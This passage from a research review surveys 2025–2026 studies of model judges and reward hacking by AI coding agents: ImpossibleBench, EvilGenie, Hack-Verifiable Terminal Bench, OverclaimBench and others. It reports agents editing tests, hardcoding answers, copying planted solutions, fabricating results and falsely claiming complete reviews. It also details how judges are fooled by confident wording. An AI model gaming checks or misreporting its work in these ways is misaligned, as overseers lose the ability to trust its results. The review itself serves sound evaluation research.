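Advani gave five models 295 tau2-bench runs to judge, with roughly equal numbers of false successes, true successes and honest failures. The main measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half. Suppose two false successes score 0.8 and 0.3, and two true successes score 0.5 and 0.1. The false success scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC below 0.5 means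 the judge tends to give true successes higher suspicion scores than false ones.

Advani used five prompts. The first gave the judge the full transcript, and the second left out the closing message. The third added a checklist of things to verify to the full transcript. The fourth included only the user's requests and the tool calls and results. The fifth gave the full transcript with an instruction to go through it turn by turn. For three of the models, Advani also added the benchmark's task specification, including the list of expected actions.

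| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| No closing message | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| No agent prose | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| Task specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | not tested | not tested |

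No combination exceeds an AUROC of 0.65. With about 100 runs in each group, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.04, so many of these scores are hard to distinguish from guessing and most differences between prompts mean little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did somewhat better than chance.

The judges may have difficulty partly because they are asked whether the agent completed the user's task, while tau2-bench checks whether the database matches a goal state that also reflects company policy. An agent that gives a customer a forbidden refund does what the customer asked but fails the check. The prompts that Advani prints do not include the policy, but the task specification lists the expected actions, which a judge could compare with the tool calls. Even with this information, Sonnet reached only 0.632. Advani concludes that the judges had enough information and failed to use it.

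The AppWorld results look worse, but they are a poor test of judging because the three judges were given only the names of the app functions that the agent called, not the data it sent or received. On 100 false successes and 100 honest failures, the best score was 0.537, from GPT-4o with a checklist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.368, which fell to 0.289 when it was also given the task and to 0.274 with the checklist.

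All 200 of those runs had failed. A perfect judge would have answered "not completed" every time with full confidence, so its AUROC would have been 0.5. The scores therefore measure whether judges were more suspicious of agents that wrongly claimed success than of agents that admitted failure, not how well a judge can separate failed runs from successful ones.

### The effect of confident language

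Advani attributes the tau2-bench results to judges treating confident closing language as evidence of completion. When Advani compared false successes with honest failures there, the AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30 for all 25 combinations of judge and basic prompt. Both groups had failed, so a judge that scored only the outcome would have rated them alike. The judges detected failure when the agent admitted it but tended to miss it when the agent claimed success. For three judges, the average suspicion score was 0.27 to 0.36 lower for runs with confident wording.

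However, those two groups differ in more than wording, because an agent that gives up also tends to make different tool calls. In a small experiment that better isolates the effect of wording, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of honest failures as confident claims of success and left everything else unchanged. Wording alone changed the verdict in 11 of 45 cases (24%) for each judge, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

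Removing the agent's confident language did not make the judges reliable either. Without the closing message, Sonnet's score rose from 0.576 to 0.640 and DeepSeek-R1's fell slightly. With all of the agent's prose removed, the best score was 0.605. If wording were the main problem, the scores should have risen much more.

*OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-using agents, includes a task that required the agent to run "git status", which lists changed files. The command never appeared in the terminal and produced no visible output, but the agent's narration outweighed the missing evidence in the judging. In another case, several judges accepted a run that a person had marked as a failure.

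### A word-counting classifier

Advani also trained much simpler classifiers to detect false successes. They use TF-IDF, which gives a word or pair of adjacent words more weight the more often it occurs in a text and the fewer other texts contain it. The classifiers learn from labelled runs which weights are associated with false success. On tau2-bench tasks absent from the training data, this method reached an AUROC of about 0.83. It takes about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge.

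In the main comparison, the classifier found 72% of false successes when it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, while the best judge found 13%. These percentages come from different mixtures of runs. About 7% of the runs in the classifier's test data were false successes. In 1,000 such runs, 70 would be false successes, and flagging 100 runs would catch about 50 of them, so about half of the flagged runs would be false alarms.

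The judge's figures imply that about 45% of the runs in its set were false successes. In 1,000 such runs there would be 450, so a perfect judge limited to flagging 100 runs would find only 22% of them. Flagging 10% of runs at random would find 10% of the false successes in either set. The judge's 13% was close to chance, but the most it could have found was 22%, while the classifier could have found 100%. The AUROCs, 0.83 against 0.64, are a fairer comparison because AUROC does not depend on the proportion of false successes.

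Even that gap may overstate the classifier's skill. Telecom accounts for 44% of the successful runs and only 2% of the false successes. A program that only identified telecom conversations and labelled them all as successes would have an AUROC of about 0.71 on the full dataset. Advani balanced the judges' test set across domains, so this shortcut would have helped the judges less. The classifier still scored 0.834 on that set, which suggests that the mix of domains does not fully explain its performance.

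The classifier probably did not just relearn Advani's wording rule, even though it reads the same closing messages that the rule used to define a false success. Removing its 30 most important words or word pairs barely changed its score, and a version trained on everything except the closing message still reached 0.924, against 0.934 for the closing message alone. However, the classifier does depend on familiar vocabulary. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought the simplest version back to about 0.8.

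Advani recommends using the classifier to choose which runs a person should review. The classifier learns what false successes usually look like in one setting and does not check whether the refund exists. An agent trained to avoid the phrases it relies on could evade detection, and the classifier misjudged the rewritten messages in 10 of 50 cases.

### A stronger judge checking individual claims

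The judges in Advani's study were much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, and they gave one verdict on an entire run. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces FaithDetector, which uses a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to split an agent's report into checkable claims and compare each one with the record of the work up to that point. It returns a verdict for each claim, with supporting evidence and an explanation. It searches using a list of common reporting errors, such as crediting a test result to the wrong version of the code or treating an edit as proof that a feature works.

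The researchers tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports written in real development sessions. One author labelled the claims against the records, and another verified the labels. A claim counted as unfaithful if the evidence contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established, so the category is broader than overclaiming. For comparison, they gave GPT-6 Astra the same reports and records and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

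| Method | Unfaithful claims found (recall) | Alarms that were correct (precision) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 86.98% | 90.93% | 93.06% |
| GPT-6 Astra, asked plainly | 59.71% | 78.75% | 80.42% |

F1 combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, which for FaithDetector are 97.21% and 88.91%. A detector that labeled every claim faithful would get a macro-F1 of about 44%, because most of the claims were faithful. When asked the plain question, the same strong model missed 40% of the unfaithful claims, so the way of asking seems to matter a great deal. Yang and colleagues note that their comparison does not isolate the effect of the error list, since the two methods also differed in other ways.

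In one case, an agent reported a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught the mismatch, but asking the plain question did not reveal it. In another case, FaithDetector was too strict. It rejected a claim that an installation command had created a file because nobody had looked at the file afterwards, although the command normally creates it.

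The gap between this 93% and Advani's 0.65 does not show that better models have solved the problem, because the two studies tested different tasks. Advani's judges had to predict whether the database matched a hidden goal, while FaithDetector had to decide whether the records supported a statement. In the sales example from the first section, the agent's statement that all tests passed is faithful, but the repair fails the state check.

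The reference answers differ as well. Yang and colleagues' annotators worked from the same records as the detector, and the evaluation left out claims they could not settle from those records, so the detector always had the evidence for the right answer. Advani's reference was the database, and a judge may not be able to work out its correct final state from a transcript. The two scores also have different scales, because AUROC measures ranking while macro-F1 depends on yes-or-no decisions. A direct test would give GPT-6 Astra the same 295 runs and prompts that Advani used.

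### What access to the environment adds

Several other studies suggest that a judge's success depends heavily on the evidence it gets. In *OpenComputer* (2026), people assessed 120 finished runs on desktop software. A state check agreed with them on 113 runs, and a model judge working from the run's record agreed on 95. The judge did worst where agents used the terminal a lot, because it saw only a small window of the terminal and had to infer the rest. The gap was narrower on individual criteria, where the state check agreed with people 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%. Small errors add up when a run must meet every criterion. At these rates, with five independent criteria, the state check would get all five right about 87% of the time and the judge about 67%.

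In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same models as judges with and without access to the environment. For tasks involving files, databases and office documents, they repeated the agent's recorded actions to recreate the final state, then let the judge inspect it. For search tasks, the judge could search the web. Access raised the average F1 of GPT-5 mini from 59.0 to 72.4 and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. The gains were 31 and 25 points for presentation slides, but only 2 and 6 points for databases. One possible reason is that a database transcript already contains query results, whereas a list of mouse clicks reveals little about how a slide looks.

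A stronger model can partly make up for a lack of access to the environment. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 from the transcript alone, better than GPT-5 mini with tools. Judges with tools did better when they interacted more with the environment, but more reasoning did not reliably help them.

Agents sometimes have evidence that they failed but do not use it. In *RUIBench* (2026), where coding agents control robots, Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed runs and Codex in 70.9%. When shown only the final camera frames that the agent had already received, a fresh judge recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

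Reading the files may not be enough to judge whether code is correct. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models estimate whether patches for 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks were correct. The judges could explore the patched repository but not run anything. They estimated average success rates of 73%, 77% and 61%, while the actual rates were 35%, 22% and 27%. AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58, about as poor as in Advani's study, even though these judges could open the files.

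Telling the judges to look for bugs made them less overconfident and raised the AUROC to 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.57 for Gemini 3 Pro. It did not help GPT-5.2-Codex tell good patches from bad ones. With only 100 tasks, the differences in AUROC could be due to chance. One patch that failed had added a new field to the list of data that a library catalogue fetches. The ordinary judge gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The judge told to look for bugs gave it 25%, because it followed the code further and found that a later function would drop the field.

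The most favourable results for model judges come from comparisons with people. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 running inside Codex agreed with human judgements on 96% of 941 decisions. Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier accepted only 1% of the failed runs in one set of web tasks and 8% in another, while the original WebVoyager evaluator accepted 45% and 60%. But the Universal Verifier also rejected nearly a third of the successful runs.

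Rosset and colleagues credit their design more than the underlying model, because giving WebVoyager's evaluator the same GPT-5.2 model only modestly improved its overall agreement with people. But the newer model made a large difference for someone mainly worried about false successes. On the first set, the upgrade alone cut the evaluator's acceptance of failed runs from 45% to 10%, though it also raised its rejection of successful runs from 24% to 44%.

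People also miss failures. After annotators read the Universal Verifier's reasons, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure.

### Training against a judge

A judge that works well on existing runs can become less reliable once its score is used as a training reward. Yang and colleagues cite a case from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a model trained to simulate environments by predicting what they would return after an agent's action, such as a terminal command. A model judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency, and training rewarded high scores.

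The simulator learned to add assurances to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. These additions raised the score without making the simulation more accurate. The case shows that training can teach a model to exploit a judge's tendency to give reassuring language higher scores. It does not show that coding agents learn to make false claims in this way, because the model was imitating tool output rather than reporting on its own work.

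The developers made three changes. They had the judge use exact matching for content with only one correct value, so self-praise there did not raise the score. They separated the prediction from the model's reasoning, so the judge never saw self-praise in the reasoning. For some of the data, they also added a program that checks the prediction and returns 0 or 1, and they weighted the judge's score and the program's result nine to one.

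## Experiments on special-casing and editing tests

An agent can also pass a state check without doing the task. It can special-case the tests by writing code that recognises their inputs and returns the expected answers, or it can tamper with the tests themselves. Either method can produce a pass on an ordinary benchmark, so researchers have built tasks in which a shortcut leaves separate evidence.

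### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests of existing benchmarks so that a correct solution would fail. Suppose a task asks for a function that returns the number of days in February of a given year. The right answer for 2024 is 29. In a "one-off" version of the task, the test for 2024 expects 30, while in a "conflicting" version, one test expects 29 and another expects 30. The instructions tell the agent to follow the written specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong. An agent that follows these instructions will fail the tests, so the researchers treat the pass rate as the cheating rate.

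Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. For tasks from SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues ran each altered suite on the original human solution and on the unchanged code, and discarded the alteration if either passed. This left 349 tasks in each version. They made another 103 in each version from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, but had no reference solutions for checking those. Agents could read and edit the test files, and could resubmit after seeing which tests had failed.

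GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 50% of the time and o3 49%, and the average across all eight models was 38%. More capable models generally cheated more, although Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 also special-cased inputs, wrote objects that count as equal to whatever a test compares them with, and wrote code that tracks earlier calls so it can return different outputs for the same input. The last two methods leave the test files unchanged, so comparing those files before and after the run would not detect them.

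Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating on the contest problems. When the prompt only asked for a function that followed the specification and told agents not to modify the tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of the conflicting tasks. When it also told them to stop and explain any flawed test, the rates fell to 1% and 33%. The SWE-bench rates above already include that stricter instruction, and loosening it raised GPT-5's rate only from 54% to 66%. Letting agents end the run by submitting a flag for human intervention had a larger effect on SWE-bench, cutting GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it did much less for Opus 4.1.

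Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss. Read-only access worked well for Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated by editing tests, but it could not stop special-casing.

Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 also judged transcripts of the cheating runs. They detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems. On SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet 4 detected 42% to 50% and Opus 4 detected 57% to 65%. In one missed case, the task was to stop using two outdated names for database settings, but the altered test required an outdated name to take priority. The agent wrote code that did this and called it "backward compatibility", and the judge accepted the explanation.

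ImpossibleBench measures what agents do when they cannot pass honestly, so its rates do not show how often they cheat on tasks they could solve. It also misses agents that try a shortcut and still fail. Some of what it counts as cheating is debatable, because a maintainer might be glad to have an agent correct a test that is plainly wrong, even though the instructions forbid it.

Newer models still cheat. Roth and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on ImpossibleBench in 2026 and found cheating rates of 78% to 100%. An agent's history can also change how it cheats. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 edited the tests in 21% of its ImpossibleBench sessions, but in 68% when it had memories of earlier, harmless sessions. Claude Fable 5's rate rose only from 11% to 14%.

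### Special-casing and held-out tests

Held-out tests are a common defence against special-casing. Suppose the February function now has two correct visible tests, for 2023 and 2024, and a held-out test for 2028. One agent writes code that returns 29 if the year is 2024 and 28 otherwise. Another lists the leap years from 2000 to 2040 and returns 29 for those.

| | 2023 (visible) | 2024 (visible) | 2028 (held-out) | 2044 (untested) |
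|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 28 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Code that recognises only 2024 | 28 | 29 | **28** | **28** |
| Code with a list up to 2040 | 28 | 29 | 29 | **28** |

The held-out test catches the code that recognises only 2024. The code with a list of leap years is also special-casing, but it passes because the list includes the hidden year. A third agent might write code that returns 29 days for February in every year divisible by 4. That code passes all the tests and is correct until 2100, which is not a leap year. We cannot tell from the results whether this agent took a shortcut or forgot the rule about centuries.

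Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, compared held-out tests with other ways of detecting shortcuts on the same runs. They used 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. For each problem, the agent got a folder with the problem statement, a solution file, the visible test cases and the script that runs them, and it could edit all of these. The researchers hid 30% of the test cases, up to ten, from the agent. They also gave a model judge the problem and the final solution, and checked whether the agent had changed or deleted the test files. A person then reviewed the runs that these methods flagged.

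Nine problems had faulty tests, most of which reject valid answers. On the other 145, clear reward hacking was rare. Codex with GPT-5 hardcoded answers in 0.7% of runs and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 in 2.1%, while Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro modified the test script in 0.7%. On the nine faulty problems, Codex hardcoded answers in four cases, Claude Code in three and Gemini CLI in two.

Claude Code also submitted "heuristic" solutions in 20.7% of its runs on the sound problems. These follow some method, like the divide-by-4 rule, but do not solve the whole problem. Gabor and colleagues count them as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking, since they could be an honest best effort.

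The detectors caught different things on the sound problems:

| What the agent did | Held-out tests | Model judge | Check for edited files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded answers and passed the visible tests | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Hardcoded some answers but failed a visible test | Looked like an ordinary failure | Caught | Missed |
| Passed the visible tests with a heuristic | Caught three, missed three | Caught | Missed |
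| Edited the test script but solved the problem | Missed | Could not see the edit | Caught |
| Solved the problem honestly, but too slowly or without an edge case | Four false alarms | At most one false alarm | No alarm |

Including the faulty problems, 14 runs passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven of these runs involved reward hacking, three used heuristics and four were honest attempts. A failed held-out test is therefore a reason to look at the code, but it does not prove cheating.

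The judge looks best in this comparison. With GPT-5, it raised one false alarm on the sound problems and had no known misses. But the reference labels came from people who reviewed only 27 runs, chosen mainly because a detector had flagged them, so a shortcut that every detector missed would count as honest work. The comparison also included only about a dozen cases of reward hacking, in short programs that are much easier to read than a large repository.

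EvilGenie may now be too easy to reveal much about strong models. When Roth and colleagues ran it on the same four models they had tested on ImpossibleBench, none hacked more than 2% of the time.

### Shortcuts in longer tasks

An agent may be more likely to cheat when honest work is possible but long. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that can all be solved honestly, with up to seven connected steps, such as cleaning data, training a model on it and reporting its accuracy. A program outside the agent's sandbox recomputes the right answer, and separate rules search the log for six kinds of exploit, so a run can count as both correct and an exploit. The exploits include using answers from files that are not part of the task, tampering with the scoring, special-casing, and faking an earlier step.

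In one such case, o3 had to extract identifiers from a large log file. It found a file of precomputed answers that belonged to the grader and copied them. The output was correct, so a check of the final state would pass it, and only the record of the file access revealed the shortcut. In another case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty model file. The submission passed the checker, which never loaded the model, but recomputing the results on hidden data showed that the figures were made up.

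Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training but received much less reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. Thaman treats this difference as evidence that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, though the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

Every model's rate rose on harder versions of the tasks, which kept the same shortcuts but took more work to solve honestly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8% and R1-Zero from 13.9% to 22.3%. With so few runs per model, small increases like Sonnet's could be due to chance, but an increase in all 13 models is unlikely to be. Zhong and colleagues found the opposite on ImpossibleBench, where agents cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier. This may be because passing a contradictory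 test in a complicated repository requires understanding the code, whereas copying a leaked answer takes little effort even when the task is hard.

Thaman left the models unchanged and made the environment harder to exploit by restricting file access, verifying each step and protecting the files that affect scoring. This reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

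Thaman checked by hand 50 runs that the detection rules had flagged and found three false alarms, in which the agent had listed a folder's contents without using them. There were no missed exploits in a sample of 50 unflagged runs, but that result is statistically compatible with exploits in up to about 6% of unflagged runs. This is close to the average rate of detected exploits, so the rules could have missed as many exploits as they found.

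### Answers planted where the agent can find them

Roth and colleagues avoid much of this uncertainty by planting the shortcut themselves. Their *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* adds an "admin" folder to each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, containing the task's reference solution and tests, as if somebody had left them there by accident. Software in the environment records every access to the planted files, and the verifier collects the record after the agent stops, so no judge has to interpret the transcript.

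The researchers ran five models with no warning and with four different warnings. The percentages below are the share of completed runs in which the agent accessed a planted solution or test.

| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid any hacking vulnerability | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
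| Avoid exploiting any information leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Do not open solution or test files | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| Do not read the "admin" folder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

A general warning roughly halved the rate for most models, and naming the forbidden files nearly eliminated it. Roth and colleagues regard the general warning as the most realistic condition because evaluators can only name weaknesses they already know about. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not follow this pattern, and in one run with the general warning, its reasoning included the claim that using the reference solution was "valid problem-solving".

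The "no warning" row should be read cautiously. The folder has a note explaining that it holds reference solutions and tests for validating the benchmark, but the note does not forbid opening them. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user so in its final report, and offered to redo the work without them. This run counts as a hack in the record, just as it would if the agent had hidden what it did.

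A flag proves only that an agent accessed a file, not that it needed the file or copied from it. Missed cheating is probably a more serious error, because an agent that exploits some other weakness in the task is never flagged. The rates are therefore a lower bound on reward hacking. *CheatBench* (2026) has the same limitation because it also plants opportunities to cheat, and a low score shows only that the agent did not take them.

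The results also show that a model's rate of one kind of cheating is a poor predictor of its rate of another. Among the four models that Roth and colleagues tested on both benchmarks, GLM-5.2 had the highest cheating rate with the planted files and the lowest on ImpossibleBench.

### A way to report broken tests

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, used EvilGenie's nine problems with faulty tests to study whether agents would report a fault if they had somewhere to report it. Eight models attempted the problems under five conditions, with 360 runs in each. In one condition, agents had a tool for sending a report to a human reviewer. In another, they had a written policy that prohibited editing tests and hardcoding answers. In the other three, they had both, neither, or only a short instruction not to reward-hack.

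Two detectors checked for reward hacking. A GPT-4o judge read the problem and the final solution but not the action log. A separate program compared the test files before and after the run. A run counted as reward hacking if either detector flagged it.

The file comparison and the judge rarely flagged the same runs. Across the four main conditions, the file comparison found 95 runs with edited tests. The judge had labelled 93 of these as legitimate or heuristic because it was given only the solution. Another 98 runs had hardcoded answers but no test edits, so the file comparison missed them. Either detector alone would have missed about half of the reward hacking.

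Gomez regraded the solutions with new checkers written from the problem statements alone and found that 70 of the 95 runs with edited tests had solved the problem correctly. In those 70 runs, the agent had changed a faulty test that would have rejected its solution. Gomez still counts them as reward hacking because the agent altered the test, but readers can use the published counts to redo the calculation without them.

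| Condition | Reward hacking, as Gomez defines it | Leaving out edits with a correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| No policy or reporting tool | 23.6% | 15.3% |
| Short instruction | 16.9% | 7.8% |
| Reporting tool only | 15.0% | 10.6% |
| Policy only | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| Policy and reporting tool | 5.3% | 3.6% |

The combination does best under both definitions of cheating, and it had no detectable effect on how many problems the agents solved. Which appears to work better, the short instruction or the reporting tool, depends on whether repairing a bad test counts as cheating.

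Agents sent reports in 154 runs, and the report named the actual fault in 153 of them. Without a reporting tool, agents often noticed a fault while reasoning but did not mention it in the submitted answer. Agents disclosed the edit in the submitted answer in only three of the 95 runs with edited tests.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found a similar lack of disclosure in another experiment with contradictory tests. Agents clearly explained the conflict to the user in 72 of 264 cheating runs (27%). One model, Qwen, edited the test file in 18 runs despite an explicit ban and described the edit as a bug fix. An agent that cheats and then reports "all tests pass" is usually not overclaiming, because the tests did pass according to the log.

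Gomez's design leaves some doubt about why the combination worked. In the prompts that introduced the reporting tool, Gomez also told agents that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests, and in the combined prompt that they "must escalate" if the task conflicted with the policy, so the wording may have contributed as much as the tool. The study also covers only nine problems, on which the starting rates ranged from 2.5% to 77.5%. Gomez dropped six other models that had hacked in less than 8% of their screening runs, so 23.6% is not typical of models in general.

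### Where the studies draw the line

These experiments disagree about which acts count as cheating, so their rates are not directly comparable.

| | Reading tests | Fitting code to tests | Altering tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench | Allowed | Cheating if the run passes | Cheating if the run passes |
| EvilGenie | Allowed | Hacking if answers are hardcoded | Hacking, except deletion after the tests pass |
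| Reward Hacking Benchmark | Exploit if the agent reads the grader's own data | Exploit | Exploit |
| Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench | Hack if the files are the planted ones | Not measured | Measured only for the planted files |
| Gomez's experiment | Allowed | Hacking if answers are hardcoded | Hacking, even if the solution is correct |

Reading visible tests is normal, because tests often specify what the code should do more precisely than the task description does. It becomes a shortcut when the tests are meant to be secret. Fitting code to tests is harder to classify, because it depends on whether the code would also work on inputs that nobody tested. A programmer who sees a failing test and adds the missing case is doing ordinary work, but one who adds only that test's input and answer is special-casing.

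Altering tests leaves the clearest evidence, but agents sometimes have good reasons to do it, since a change to a feature may require changes to its old tests. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes a coding agent trained on automatically generated tasks, also takes into account whether an edit could affect the score. Its detectors count a patch that weakens an unprotected existing test as reward hacking. If an agent edits a file that the harness later overwrites, they record the intent but treat the edit as ineffective.

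*The Verification Horizon* divides these acts into finer categories, using training runs of a Qwen model on repository tasks. "Test-oracle tampering" means changing tests or expected outputs, and "evaluation-harness tampering" means changing which tests run or how they run. "Visible-test overfitting" means specialising code to the visible tests. "Evaluator-aware patching" means choosing a change because of how the grader is likely to work. The Qwen Team also tracked agents that searched the repository's history, looked up the fix online or retrieved the solution itself.

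| Behaviour | Share of runs | Share of those runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 60.0% |
| Visible-test overfitting | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching repository history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Evaluator-aware patching | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Evaluation-harness tampering | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up the fix online | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Test-oracle tampering | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Retrieving the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

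Runs with test-related shortcuts passed less often than average, but agents may resort to shortcuts when they are already stuck, so this does not show that the shortcuts lowered their chances. The categories are also broad. In one example of test-oracle tampering, an agent added a separate test file to reproduce a bug, which many programmers would consider good practice.

Runs in which the agent retrieved the solution passed most often, and a state check cannot identify them, as with the copied commit in the sales example. The Qwen Team therefore used a monitor during training to check the action log and penalise suspicious access to information. On three versions of SWE-bench, the average share of runs that passed and triggered the monitor fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The team used the same kind of monitor to apply the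 penalty and measure the improvement, so these figures would not reveal any shortcuts the model had learned that the monitor did not detect.

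## Experiments on whether agents report their work truthfully

The experiments on shortcuts scored what agents did, and an agent that cheated could still report its work accurately. Other researchers score the report, usually by comparing it with the agent's action log. Yang and colleagues point out that developers and later agents use the report to decide how to proceed. A false report can therefore do damage even when the code is sound.

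### Reviewing hundreds of files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which an agent reviews a collection of files and writes a one-page brief. The collections are a billing service (100 files), an infrastructure configuration (100), a payments service awaiting release (221), a set of mathematical proofs (240) and a software team's backlog (519 documents). Nothing is broken or missing. Each collection fits in the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of all eight proprietary models tested. The prompt also asks the agent to explain how it scoped its review.

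The proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. That left 1,140 runs.

To measure how much an agent read, the researchers find every line that occurs in only one file of the collection. A file counts as touched if any of its unique lines appears in the output of a tool call. Opening the file counts, as does a search that prints one of these lines, but listing the file's name does not. Reading by subagents (separate model sessions that the agent starts and directs) also counts.

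When an agent has touched every file, the program marks the run as complete and no judge sees it. Otherwise a model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, receives the agent's final message, its brief and the list of touched and untouched files. The judge does not see the transcript, so it only has to classify what the agent wrote. It can choose an admission, which discloses the gap, an omission, which leaves the gap unmentioned, or an explicit overclaim, which falsely states that the agent read everything. Smyth and colleagues call the last two "misleading". Three runs on the payments service show the difference:

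| Label | What the agent told the user | Untouched files, of 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | It read about 100 files in full and searched the rest for particular problems | 54 |
| Omission | It "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" and inspected certain parts | 85 |
| Explicit overclaim | It read all 221 modules, "not a sample" | 46 |

The touched-file rule favours the agent because it counts a run as complete if the agent saw at least one line of every file. It can therefore miss a false claim of full reading, but it cannot make a full reading look incomplete. In one run that counts as complete, GPT-5.6-sol said it had read all 240 proofs but had seen only 57% of the lines. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the text.

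Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). In 622 of those (80.4%) the report was misleading.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Admission | Omission | Explicit overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 17.3% | 18.7% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
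| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 56.1% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 3.8% | 39.7% | 56.4% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 15.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 35.0% | 13.3% | 51.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 33.3% | 8.3% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 14.9% | 22.4% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 17.5% | 8.8% | 73.7% |
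| All | 774 of 1,140 | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

Agents falsely claimed a complete review in 409 runs. They touched everything in 366 runs, so at most 366 claims of a complete review were true. At least 53% of these claims were therefore false, even under the lenient rule.

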